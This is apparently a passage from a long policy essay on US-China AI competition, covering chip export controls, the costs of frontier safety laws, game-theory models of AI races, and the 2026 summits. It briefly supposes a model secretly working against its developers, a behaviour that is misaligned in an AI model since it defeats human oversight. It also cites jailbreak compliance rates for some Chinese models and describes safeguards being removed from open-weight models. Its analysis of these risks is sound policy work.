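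Selling chips to China would make far more difference. The essay cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, it would add about 10 times as much, and with large legal sales the ratio could fall to about 2.

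The 1% figure is rough because it rests partly on informal conversations with people at AI companies. Even if the safety rules cost 20%, ten times the essay's higher estimate, the American advantage would still be about 8.3 to 1. The calculation covers only testing, disclosure and similar requirements, so it doesn't show that a long slowdown would leave that advantage largely intact.

Anyone who opposes safety laws for fear of China should therefore oppose chip sales much more strongly. But David Sacks opposed safety regulation and worked to loosen the chip controls. A trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also resisted tighter controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months for permission to sell to China, and in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

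Licensing records that a House committee chair released in November 2026 show that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May, Lau and colleagues report. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. The licences are good evidence that Nvidia and the administration wanted these sales, but none of the approved chips had shipped by May. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

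The government has since tightened its policy. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it blacklisted seven companies in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia accused of helping China get restricted chips. House leaders of both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Much of the pressure came from a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its members.

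### The sellers' case

People who want to sell chips to China also make a strategic argument. David Sacks says it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have more reason to build its own. Nvidia would keep the revenue, and Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei would have fewer customers. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, took a more moderate position in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). She agreed that export controls should cover the most advanced chips, but wanted AI systems around the world to use American technology.

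Economists partly support this view. In a Kent Clark Center poll weighted by respondents' confidence, 63% agreed that American controls would substantially raise China's presence in the chip industry over the next ten years, and 4% disagreed. However, one respondent, Pinelopi Goldberg, said her own research had convinced her that past controls had slowed China down. Both could be true, since controls might hold China back for several years and leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards.

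Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began, and has still achieved little. It cites an analysis forecasting that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Astral Codex Ten essay adds that China can buy American chips and develop its own at the same time. China has also restricted purchases of Nvidia chips, which the economist David Autor took as a sign that it was determined to become independent. The sellers' strategy can't work if the Chinese government won't let its companies depend on American chips.

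Some opponents of the controls also say that scarcity forces Chinese developers to become more efficient. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes Chinese developers adapting with models that need less computing power, but also finds that the controls made their work more expensive and uncertain. The essay responds that if a shortage of chips makes developers stronger, costly safety rules should make American developers stronger too, which opponents of those rules don't believe.

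The disagreement over chip sales depends largely on how soon AI will become extremely powerful. If the next few years are decisive, it matters little who leads the chip industry in 2036. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan calls the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". Someone who agrees can consistently see the race as a long contest for customers and favour selling chips. They could also oppose rules that make it harder for hospitals or small businesses to adopt AI. But they would have little reason to use competition with China as an argument against a frontier safety law, because a few weeks of testing would hardly matter in a contest that lasts decades.

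### People who mean it

Anthropic supports both export controls and safety rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that selling these chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Anthropic also reverses the usual China argument, saying that a close race would push companies to release models too quickly and make governments reluctant to regulate, so a lead of 12 to 24 months would make safety easier.

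This position is coherent, but Anthropic's support for export controls is weak evidence of sincerity, because the company doesn't sell chips and the controls handicap its Chinese competitors. Its support for safety rules that it would have to follow is better evidence. Companies can use fear of China to get rules they want as well as to avoid rules they dislike. In July 2026, officials were threatening to act against Chinese AI companies over alleged theft of intellectual property. Zuckerberg opposed a ban on Chinese models and warned of "regulatory capture" by American frontier developers, according to OODA Loop's *Mark Zuckerberg says US should not ban Chinese AI*.

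Many officials and security experts who believe the United States is in an AI race with China have no obvious commercial motive. At a congressional hearing covered in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, the Republican John Moolenaar said the United States had to keep "a decisive lead" and asked why China was so desperate for American-designed chips. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters, who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff "came back to China". Biden's administration restricted chip exports but also issued the AI order that Trump later revoked, so believing in a race did not stop it from regulating.

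US officials who sincerely believe they are racing China can still make it harder for people there to argue for restraint. The Trump administration opened its July 2025 AI plan by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance in AI". Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

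## Does competition with China make slowing down irrational?

The usual China argument is that the United States should race whether or not China slows down. If China doesn't slow down, the United States loses by slowing down, and if China does, the United States could win by racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this reasoning holds.

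### A race between two countries

Suppose the United States and China each choose once between racing to build the most powerful AI and slowing down to make it safer. Winning alone is worth 100 to a country, a tie 50 and defeat 0. A catastrophe subtracts 1,000 from each country's score, whoever caused it. If both slow down, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.2%. It rises to 2% if one races and 3% if both do. All these numbers are invented.

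If both countries slow down, each can expect 0.998 × 50 − 0.002 × 1,000, or 47.9. If both race, each can expect 0.97 × 50 − 0.03 × 1,000, or 18.5. A country that races alone can expect 78, and the one that slowed down can expect −20. The table gives these results from the American side, and repeats the calculation for higher risks:

| | Low risk (0.2%, 2%, 3%) | Medium risk (0.8%, 8%, 12%) | High risk (2%, 20%, 30%) |
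|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 47.9 | 41.6 | 29 |
| Only the US races | 78 | 12 | −120 |
| Only China races | −20 | −80 | −200 |
| Both race | 18.5 | −76 | −265 |

When the risk is low, the United States does better by racing, whether or not China races. Its payoff is 78 instead of 47.9 if China slows down, and 18.5 instead of −20 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 18.5 each, although each would get 47.9 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down wouldn't solve it, because each country would gain by breaking the promise.

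When the risk is high, slowing down is best whatever the other country does. Even if China races, racing too would raise the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 30%, and a possible tie isn't worth that. The two cases differ only in what the countries believe about the danger, not in their character or values, and those beliefs determine which game they are playing.

At medium risk, each country should do whatever it expects the other to do. If both slow down, neither gains by cheating, but if each expects the other to race, both will race. Reliable information about the other side could solve this problem of trust. If the three risks stay in the same proportions, racing is always best when a two-sided race carries less than about a 7.5% chance of catastrophe, and slowing down is always best above about 13%.

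The two countries may have different beliefs. If American leaders accept the high figures and Chinese leaders accept the low ones, America slows down, China races, and the result is −200 by America's estimate. Slowing down is still America's best choice, but America would gain much more by convincing China that the danger is real.

The choice also depends on how bad defeat would be. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as a catastrophe should score defeat at −1,000 instead of 0. In the high-risk case, America should then race if China races, because racing scores −265 and slowing down alone scores −1,000. But if China slows down, America should too, because slowing down scores 29 and racing scores −120. This view of China can therefore justify refusing to slow down alone, but at this level of risk it can't justify refusing to slow down with China.

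### Leaving the catastrophe out

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, disputes the common view that everyone would like to stop but nobody can. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends something close to that view. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. By this measure, a country that pauses to work on safety while its rival continues becomes less secure, so both race.

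That formula assigns no loss to an AI catastrophe, so a country using it would race even if racing were certain to destroy it. The paper justifies the formula on the grounds that strategic defeat is an immediate risk and misalignment a future one. This may fairly describe how some officials think, but it can't show that racing is in their country's interest.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing also make a race dangerous. They think that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it increases the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, like the medium-risk case above.

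Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated where one kind of game turns into another. In their model, two states choose between racing and pausing. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, and a winner that paused has none. They measure the cost of losing control against the value of winning safely. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what building superintelligence would take, their formulas give these results:

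- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it expects the other to.
- Above 8.9 times, both pause regardless.

Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

A state that is ahead has more reason to pause than its rival because it will probably win anyway, while the state behind may see cutting corners as its only chance. By this reasoning, if the United States is ahead, it has a stronger case for caution than China does, but also good reason to worry that China won't follow.

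The 15% figure matters a lot and has weak support. Roussel and colleagues took it partly from surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale, but those researchers were estimating the danger from advanced AI, not how much of it a pause would remove. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's AI order, which President Trump later revoked. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, though anyone can check the formulas.

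### How much care a competitor takes

Countries and companies can also choose how careful to be, not just whether to race or stop. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice as a contest between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of precaution, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

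A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If the enmity is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of them reduces its precautions by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which it has a 1/*n* chance of doing. The gain and the loss balance when *s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses:

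*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, it is 50%. More teams or more enmity raise this risk, while a higher μ lowers it because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The surprising result concerns information. These percentages follow from the paper's formulas:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
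|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

It is always safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that discovers it is weak will probably lose if it is careful, so it has little to lose by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, a leader that sees a competitor close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how hostile they are to each other and how much skill matters.

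The percentages don't show how great the real danger is. In this model, nothing is worse than losing to a hated rival, whereas in the two-country game above, a catastrophe is far worse than defeat. Competitors who believed catastrophe was far worse would take more care than the teams in this model do.

Later work also qualifies the result about information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that learning about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, while close rivals have more reason to take risks. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning. So telling officials that every month counts may make them more reckless if they believe it.

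A country that is behind doesn't always risk using a technology before learning how to make it safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models this decision, found that a trailing state often holds back unless it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state isn't very capable.

### When rivals can respond to each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's teams choose their precautions once. Real competitors can watch each other and change course, which makes information much more useful.

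In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that each develop a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. When the danger is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they avoid a disastrous race, because one can stop knowing that its rival will then have no reason to continue and will stop too. If the news arrives too slowly, both may keep going until disaster is certain.

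Trust matters as well. In one version, each company suspects that the other might be a fanatic who will never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, both always race to disaster. Faster monitoring can do harm at first, because each company wants the other to stop first and now loses less by waiting. With still faster monitoring, stopping early becomes possible again.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled when two profit-seeking companies would do this without government help. The companies in the model can speed up, pause and resume, and the danger starts when AI's capabilities get ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, the companies only race. When it is high, keeping pace with safety research is stable and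 constant racing is not. At intermediate risk, either can happen.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a company that waits for it gives up less growth. In one of the paper's numerical examples, safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development. The rate of disaster then has to reach 0.5 per unit of time before the companies can settle into pacing, and exceed 1 before constant racing stops being an option. If safety research moves at 90% of the top speed, these thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Funding safety research could therefore make a slowdown more likely as well as making AI safer.

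Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide its best models for months before releasing them, it can build a large lead before its rival notices. At moderate levels of risk, restraint then lasts only if the rival notices soon enough.

Both papers are about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China. Both papers assume that each side knows how dangerous the technology is, but governments don't know this. Still, the papers explain why information can encourage recklessness in one model, where it reveals that a rival is close behind, and make restraint possible in another, where each side can see when the other stops. An agreement to slow down mainly needs the second kind of information, which verification provides.

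People don't always behave as game theory recommends. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had volunteers play a simplified AI race. How safely they played depended largely on their position in the race and on earlier moves. Once the researchers controlled for these, the volunteers' general willingness to take risks didn't significantly predict their choices. Many kept choosing unsafe development even when it put them at substantial risk. These exploratory analyses of a laboratory game are only suggestive, but they give some reason to doubt that evidence of danger would be enough to make a country slow down while it was losing.

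### Would an American lead last?

None of these models can predict how long a real lead would last or how much a safety law would slow developers down. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, addresses both questions in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He argues that giving up regulation to win the AI race makes sense only if three claims are true, and he rejects all of them: that the resulting lead will last, that regulation slows developers down, and that getting ahead makes the country safer overall.

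Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index as evidence of how long a lead lasts. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. He explains that ideas spread through openly released models, security breaches and researchers who change jobs, and that the cost of matching an existing model falls quickly.

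These figures probably make the gap look smaller than it was. A test can't reveal much difference between two models that both score near the top, and someone comparing chatbot answers may not notice which model is better at designing a virus. But later estimates also put the American lead at months.

A short American lead is a serious problem for anyone who wants to win first and regulate afterwards, because there would be little time to regulate before China caught up. It matters much less to someone who only wants to avoid falling behind, though a four-month slowdown could still put China in front if America is three months ahead. Chinese developers who learn from American models might also slow down, since they would have fewer new ideas to copy, but nobody can be sure by how much.

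A lead of even a few months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself very quickly. A reader of one essay objected that a rival might start improving its own AI a few months later and then do so faster, but conceded that the leader might prevent this, for example by buying up all the chips.

### What do safety rules cost?

Abiri argues that well-designed regulation often speeds up innovation. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. In Britain, a scheme that lets companies test financial products under supervision cut approval times by 40%.

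These examples show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but not that it is faster than no regulation. A drug company still has to wait about ten months for a typical review, which would be a very long delay in AI. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can be expensive, and estimates that an American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis cost banks over $50 billion a year. He also reports that China's security review delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months. Regulation therefore slows Chinese companies too, but this also shows that a government review can take long enough to matter.

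Frontier safety laws such as SB 53 require much less. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that they add 1–2% to training costs. He starts with the cost of testing models for dangerous abilities. By his estimate, METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do this testing, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work and expects OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add about 0.1%. He raises this to 1% to allow for delay, staff and added complexity, and to as much as 2% for rules that might come later.

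Alexander thinks America's tenfold lead in computing power is worth one to two years of progress. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, a 2% increase in costs would shorten it by three to six days.

The essayist Rohit Krishnan replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that safety work can't be separated so neatly from the rest of a company. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees (2.5%) work in its legal department, but Krishnan thinks the department slows the business by much more than 2.5%. Rules can similarly slow every decision, and may put off talented young researchers who dislike paperwork.

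This is a reasonable objection to counting only the testers' salaries. But the 1% estimate already includes some delay and complexity, and Krishnan doesn't offer a measurement to replace it. If the true cost were 20%, the same calculation would put the loss at one to two months. That would hardly matter in a slow contest, but it might if AI were rapidly improving itself. Krishnan says the answer depends on how fast AI progresses and how soon China could catch up. He also agrees that most current proposals don't seem to do serious damage.

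Krishnan worries more about the rules that would follow, because regulation tends to grow. His examples are finance after 2008 and aviation after the September 11 attacks. Alexander uses the aviation example to support regulation, arguing that modest rules now could prevent a disaster that would make governments overreact. Both industries got their stricter rules after a disaster, so the examples fit Alexander's argument better.

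Some safety rules might even help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect their models from theft, and chip tracking would make it harder to smuggle chips to China. Krishnan answers that companies already have strong reasons to protect models worth billions of dollars, and that theft doesn't seem to explain most of China's progress.

Alexander's estimate of 1–2% covers rules for the developers of frontier models, not laws like Colorado's original AI act, which would have required schools, hospitals and businesses to review their AI systems for discrimination every year. He thinks such laws could do much more to help China, which hopes to gain an advantage by putting AI to use faster. It's therefore a mistake to use his figure to defend AI regulation in general, or the costs of Colorado's law to attack SB 53.

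### Would winning make a country safer?

A country that builds the most powerful AI first may deter its enemies and find weaknesses in their weapons before they find weaknesses in its own. Some people in the AI industry add that democracies need to build it first so that authoritarian governments can't decide how the technology is used. Abiri replies that building an AI system first doesn't keep it under control. If a rival can steal the model and remove its safeguards, the rival gains a weapon that the winner paid to develop.

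He supports this partly by stating that Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but his sources describe the 2023 leak of the original LLaMA and the removal of safeguards from Llama 2. Those cases still support his broader point that models can spread beyond their developers' control.

Abiri's argument is strongest for engineered diseases. An American model that helps terrorists make a virus endangers Americans whether or not America leads China in AI. Safeguards on American models reduce this danger, but they may only delay it if a foreign company later releases an equally capable model without them.

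If the danger is misaligned AI, winning the race is worthwhile only if the winner can control what it has built. Abiri points out that a country that can't may have no second chance. Supporters of faster development answer that researchers need access to the most advanced models to learn how to control them. Abiri replies that safety tests and gradual release would still give researchers that access. This is a good defence of testing rules, but it doesn't address a halt to training, which would keep researchers from studying more capable models for as long as it lasted.

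None of this shows that coming second would be safe. A rival with a large military advantage could threaten the United States even if the rival's AI worked perfectly. Someone who believes that AI is easy to control and that China would abuse a lead has a coherent reason to race. Abiri's evidence about weak safeguards won't change their mind unless it changes their estimate of the risk.

### Cheap rules and a real slowdown

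Alexander's estimate of 1–2% applies only to rules that require testing and disclosure, which cost money. A slowdown would also take time. If America is one to two years ahead, a six-month halt in training would use up a quarter to half of its lead, while the safety rules would use up a few days. If the lead is only six months, the halt could use up all of it.

Alexander treats a pause separately for this reason, and notes that most people who want a pause want China to stop too. Pause AI, a campaign group he describes as the most extreme of these advocates, mainly asks for an international pause enforced by a treaty that China would have to sign.

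Many rules would require more of developers than publishing a plan but less than halting all training. If a developer has to wait four weeks for test results before it releases a model, it loses four weeks of sales, but its researchers can keep working on the next model. A four-week ban on using the model inside the company would set the developer back further, especially if the model did much of the research. People who argue that a rule would hand victory to China should therefore say whether it delays sales or research, and for how long.

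A law could also require a halt only when tests found something alarming, such as a model secretly working against its developers. This would barely slow American developers while the danger seemed low, which is when the two-country game favours racing. The halt would come only after the evidence had made slowing down more sensible. At medium risk, though, America should still stop only if it expected China to stop as well. Sharing the test results with China could help, since Chinese leaders would have the same reason to stop if they believed them.

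## Is China racing, and would it accept limits?

If America should stop only when it expects China to stop, American leaders need to know what China is trying to do. The Chinese government could be competing hard in AI without trying to reach superintelligence first. It could also accept some limits and refuse others, as it did in 2026.

### What China's government wants from AI

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee in April, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI. Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution think tank, said they want AI to improve factories, hospitals, laboratories and government services. Their main programme for this is the AI+ initiative, for which an August 2025 State Council directive set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027 and more than 90% by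 2030. China could meet those targets without having the world's best model.

Robots are a large part of the strategy, because China already makes many of their parts. One company, Unitree, built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and China's latest five-year plan makes AI in robots and other machines a major priority. The plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially on chips. Chan compares the chip programme to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to make chips rather than to build a superintelligent system, though the chips could later be used to train one.

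Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about trying to achieve AGI, according to Chan. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said at a company conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. But Alibaba sells computing power, so Wu has a reason to say this whatever the company's real plans are.

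Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. But low spending doesn't prove that Chinese companies don't want to build superintelligence, because they are short of both capital and chips.

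China's use of AI can threaten the United States even if nobody in China is building superintelligence. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army is buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. An agreement that covered only superintelligence would not limit most of this military competition.

### How far behind China is

Most estimates from the spring of 2026 put the best Chinese models several months behind the best American ones. Chan based this estimate on tests of mathematics, reasoning, programming and long tasks. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) reports that Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, speaking at the same hearing, repeated the common view that China was about seven months behind.

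Stanford researchers reported in April that Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese model by only 2.7%, and concluded that China had nearly erased the American lead. Their figure for February 2025 was 1.7%. If the two figures are comparable, the lead grew slightly over the year. Neither can be converted into a lead in months, since a small difference in scores may take a long time to close.

Estimates of this kind usually compare models that outsiders can test, so they miss models that companies don't release publicly. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws on its own, only to selected partners. One Chinese security analyst compared the model to "a fully automatic Gatling gun" and said China was still sharpening its swords.

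The gap in computing power is much wider. Anthropic cites a study estimating that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if the US government tightened its restrictions. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of it in 2025. Still, Chan expects individual Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's, and Chinese factories can't yet make advanced chips in large numbers. Chinese chipmakers hope to raise production of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a year to 100,000 within one to two years.

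Chinese developers have stayed so close with so little computing power partly by making their models efficient. Many of these models, for example, use only a fraction of their internal connections to process each piece of text. Developers have also used smuggled chips, rented American chips in Southeast Asia, and trained their models on the answers of stronger ones, which is called distillation. Anthropic says Chinese companies have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models.

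Anthropic thinks the gap would grow to 12 to 24 months if the United States stopped distillation and the evasion of chip controls. Chan agrees that distillation is serious but says it can't fully explain Chinese progress, because Chinese researchers have published innovations of their own. This disagreement also affects the case for a slowdown, because an American pause would hold Chinese developers back only to the extent that they depend on American models.

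### What Chinese law requires

China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023, earlier than the European Union or any American state. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services prohibit content that threatens state power and require companies to uphold "core socialist values". A public service that could influence opinion must also register its algorithms and pass a security assessment, the review that delayed Baidu's chatbot.

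The government weakened these rules before they took effect. A draft from April 2023 would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final rules only require them to take effective measures to improve that data. The final rules also exempt AI that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a developer can build a dangerous model and use it in-house without this review, much as OpenBrain avoids the British testers in AI 2027.

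Chinese companies seem to take political censorship much more seriously than catastrophic misuse. DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Yet when the US government's AI testing centre used a common technique for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. In 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none of those results covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Anthropic, which collected these figures, competes with the companies it criticises, but Chan also cites the testing centre's findings and reaches a similar conclusion.

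Newer Chinese models have shown the same weakness. According to Anthropic, an independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than leading American models did.

Chinese companies also often publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the model and remove its safeguards, and the company can't take it back if it turns out to be dangerous.

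The Chinese government clearly has the power to hold back a model, and it has used that power mainly to control speech. Its record shows that it could enforce a slowdown on companies' public products, but gives little evidence of whether it would want to.

### The meetings of 2026

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

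In September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, the US and China held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led it.

At the Washington summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Both governments confirmed this, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also promised in a fact sheet to continue a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another meeting by November. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

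Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's AI accident for a deliberate attack, but it does little to prevent the accident. Gilad Abiri made this point in a November commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin and argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

Bessent similarly said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a much smaller step than agreeing on a test that a model must pass, but it would give each side a better idea of what the other considers dangerous. United Daily News reported that the next dialogue would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it did.

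Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This was the most specific commitment of the year, but the public evidence for it is Bessent's account. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included it.

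The Chinese government's account was more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz noted that China's foreign ministry didn't mention specific limits on military systems.

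Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human. The first version would require a person to be involved each time a drone selected a target, while the second would let a general approve an operation and leave every strike in it to AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

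Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards for AI. When the interviewer asked what these would be, Trump said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

Neither the United States nor China agreed to slow AI development at either summit. Trump said at the Shenzhen gathering that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. An opinion article in The Indian Express, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, argues that alert systems and shared testing methods are more realistic, because both governments want powerful AI for themselves but neither wants criminals to have it.

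### Why China rejects a slowdown

Xi warned in June 2026 about a possible "loss of control" of AI, and has since called several times for humans to stay in control of it. But the Chinese government has rejected calls to slow development. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the government sees these calls as an attempt by the United States to assert its dominance (*U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*).

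Dario Amodei's proposal for slowing down gave Chinese officials some reason to think a slowdown was meant to keep China behind. He wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they could slow down safely. China's foreign ministry answered that "narratives of threat" only disrupted global AI governance.

A pause that applied equally to both countries would also favour the United States. If China is seven months behind and both countries stop for a year, then resume at their old speeds, China will still be seven months behind. A Chinese official could believe that AI is dangerous and still refuse a pause that would make the American lead permanent.

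Chinese leaders may also think the danger is further away. Chan, quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, says American companies already use AI to develop better AI and worry that humans could lose control of the process. Chinese companies have less computing power and expect to reach that point much later. China's leaders worry more that AI could help start a mass movement against the Communist Party.

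China's chip shortage therefore has two opposite effects on the chances of a slowdown. It makes a pause less risky for the United States, because China would need longer to overtake the United States. But it also makes the danger feel less urgent in China. In terms of the two-country game, Chinese leaders may be using the low-risk figures while some Americans use the high-risk ones.

Some people in China disagree with the government. Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, wrote in a paper shared with CBS News that the danger of human extinction was growing by the day. Researchers like him could help convince Chinese leaders that the risk is real, and would probably be more persuasive than an American company that also wants to keep chips out of China.

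The two governments also disagree about where to negotiate. China's foreign ministry wants AI to be governed mainly through the United Nations, although it will continue the dialogue with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump rejected international cooperation of this kind in a speech to the UN in September. China therefore gives up little by proposing global rules as long as the United States is certain to refuse them.

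### Could China change course or cheat?

China's government could change its adoption strategy. If Chinese leaders decided that superintelligence would settle the contest with America, they could order companies to pool their chips and researchers. They would have plenty of electricity. Chan says that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and that it has added as much over the past four years as the entire American grid has.

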